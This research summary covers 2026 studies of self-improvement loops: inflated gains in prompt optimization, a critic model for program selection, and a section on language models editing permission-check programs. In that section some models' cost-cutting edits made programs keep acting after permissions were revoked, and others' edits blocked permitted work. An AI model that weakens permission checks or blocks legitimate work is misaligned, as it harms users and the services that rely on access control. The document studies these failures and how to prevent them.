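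Suppose every rewrite makes the system 8 points worse, and the measured change has random error with a standard deviation of 8 points, which is realistic with 16 questions. A single rewrite looks better than the current instruction 16% of the time. With four independent rewrites, at least one looks better half the time. An accepted rewrite appears to gain about 4 points on average but loses 8. This is the optimizer's curse, and its effect lasts because the next round starts from the harmful rewrite.

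In a preregistered study, Hu and Tang ran loops on three tasks, with eight seeds in each of four settings. The final instruction's score exceeded its accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points when candidates were scored on 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when they were scored on 256. The larger set also produced better instructions for classifying questions in the TREC collection, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On GSM8K, the larger set made no clear difference.

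However, the loops did not generally leave the system worse than it started. Hu and Tang expected a loss on a banking task, but with 16 questions accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. The loop's own score rose by 12.5 points in the same runs.

They also compared stricter rules with simply accepting any measured improvement.

| Rule, with 16 questions | Effect on final accuracy |
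|---|---|
| Accept only a statistically significant improvement | −7.4 and −12.3 points on TREC (two models) |
| Accept only if the estimated true gain is positive, given results from a pilot | −2.1 points on average |
| Pick a winner on half the questions and confirm it on the other half | −1.6 points on average |

The last two differences could be due to chance, but no rule beat simple acceptance over whole runs. A significance test blocks many good first rewrites along with the harmful later ones, because a rewrite must fix at least five of the 16 questions to pass at the usual 5% level, and more than five if it breaks any.

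Stricter acceptance rules helped with isolated decisions on new questions, mainly by accepting fewer changes. They may add little in a loop that reuses the same questions, because an instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, which later rewrites already have to beat. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It can block both harmful and good changes.

Changing the generator helped more than changing the rule. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gain on TREC rose to between 26 and 33 points.

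Commonly used prompt optimizers also report inflated gains. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's own score rose 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. Hu and Tang recommend testing the first and final instructions on questions the loop never used. With 64 such questions, the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

### Unsafe programs that stay in use

A loop may keep a bad version even after that version fails a test. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that check whether an agent has permission to act. Language models repeatedly edited these programs to lower running cost or make the code clearer, and every edited version had to meet the same safety requirements.

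A program can save money by storing the result of a permission check and repeating the check only when the user's access token changes. This is safe until the service introduces delegated permissions, which someone else can revoke without changing the token. If someone does so, the cheaper program keeps acting without permission, while the original, which checks every time, remains correct.

Zhang and colleagues introduced changes of this kind after four rounds of editing. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol edited, 22 became unsafe. Programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited tended to block permitted work instead, and those that Qwen3 Coder edited stayed correct. All the programs had passed the same earlier tests, so the failure depended strongly on the generator.

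They then ran 48 loops that stored every version in an archive and chose the one with the best score. The table compares two ways of choosing from the same archives after 100 edits: using the old scores, or running the current tests on the archived versions. The independent tests combined events in ways that had not occurred in the loop.

| How the system chose a program | Unsafe, current tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
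|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
| Current tests | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 42 of 48 |

Every archive with an unsafe winner also contained a correct program, so a perfect selector would have avoided the failure. The failure therefore came from selecting by outdated scores.

Failures can also persist when the choice doesn't depend on cost. If the current program and all its proposed replacements fail the tests, many loops keep the current one. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT and Sonnet the same 42 failed programs to repair. No version passed in 6 of GPT's cases and 8 of Sonnet's. In all of these cases, keeping the current program left it unsafe, while returning to the original restored safety.

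Selecting for lower cost can still be safe. When the system ran the full tests each time, or reverted to an older version that passed the current tests, the final programs were fully correct and cost over 43% less to run, excluding the cost of testing.

### A critic that nearly reached the ceiling

A learned selector can also work almost perfectly. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a name, and asked for a program that would also work on other inputs. The model wrote eight programs per task, and an exact check discarded those that failed either example. A second copy of the model, trained as a critic, then chose among the rest.

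In one run on 200 tasks, the critic raised success from 33.5% to 42.5%, where a perfect selector would have reached 44%. Over six runs with different examples, the critic improved every run, by an average of 9.1 points. In the two runs that Strozzi analyzed in detail, all of the gain came from tasks where the remaining programs disagreed on new inputs. On those tasks in the first run, the critic raised the number of successes from 24 to 42 out of 45.

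The conditions favored the critic. It had trained on programs from the same generator with exact labels, and it chose from a small pool. Its choices were never used to train the generator, so the generator could not adapt to the critic's mistakes. Strozzi did not test the critic with much larger pools.

Strozzi also trained the generator on its own programs, keeping only those that an exact check had confirmed on other inputs. The trained model solved more tasks than the untrained one with eight attempts, but with 64 attempts it solved fewer in all four series of training runs. Even with correct rewards, training had mostly increased the frequency of programs the model could already write, while other correct programs became rarer.

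This may not hold for longer training. Strozzi cites ProRL, a much longer reinforcement learning project whose trained model reportedly solved problems that the original model had failed to solve at any number of attempts tested.
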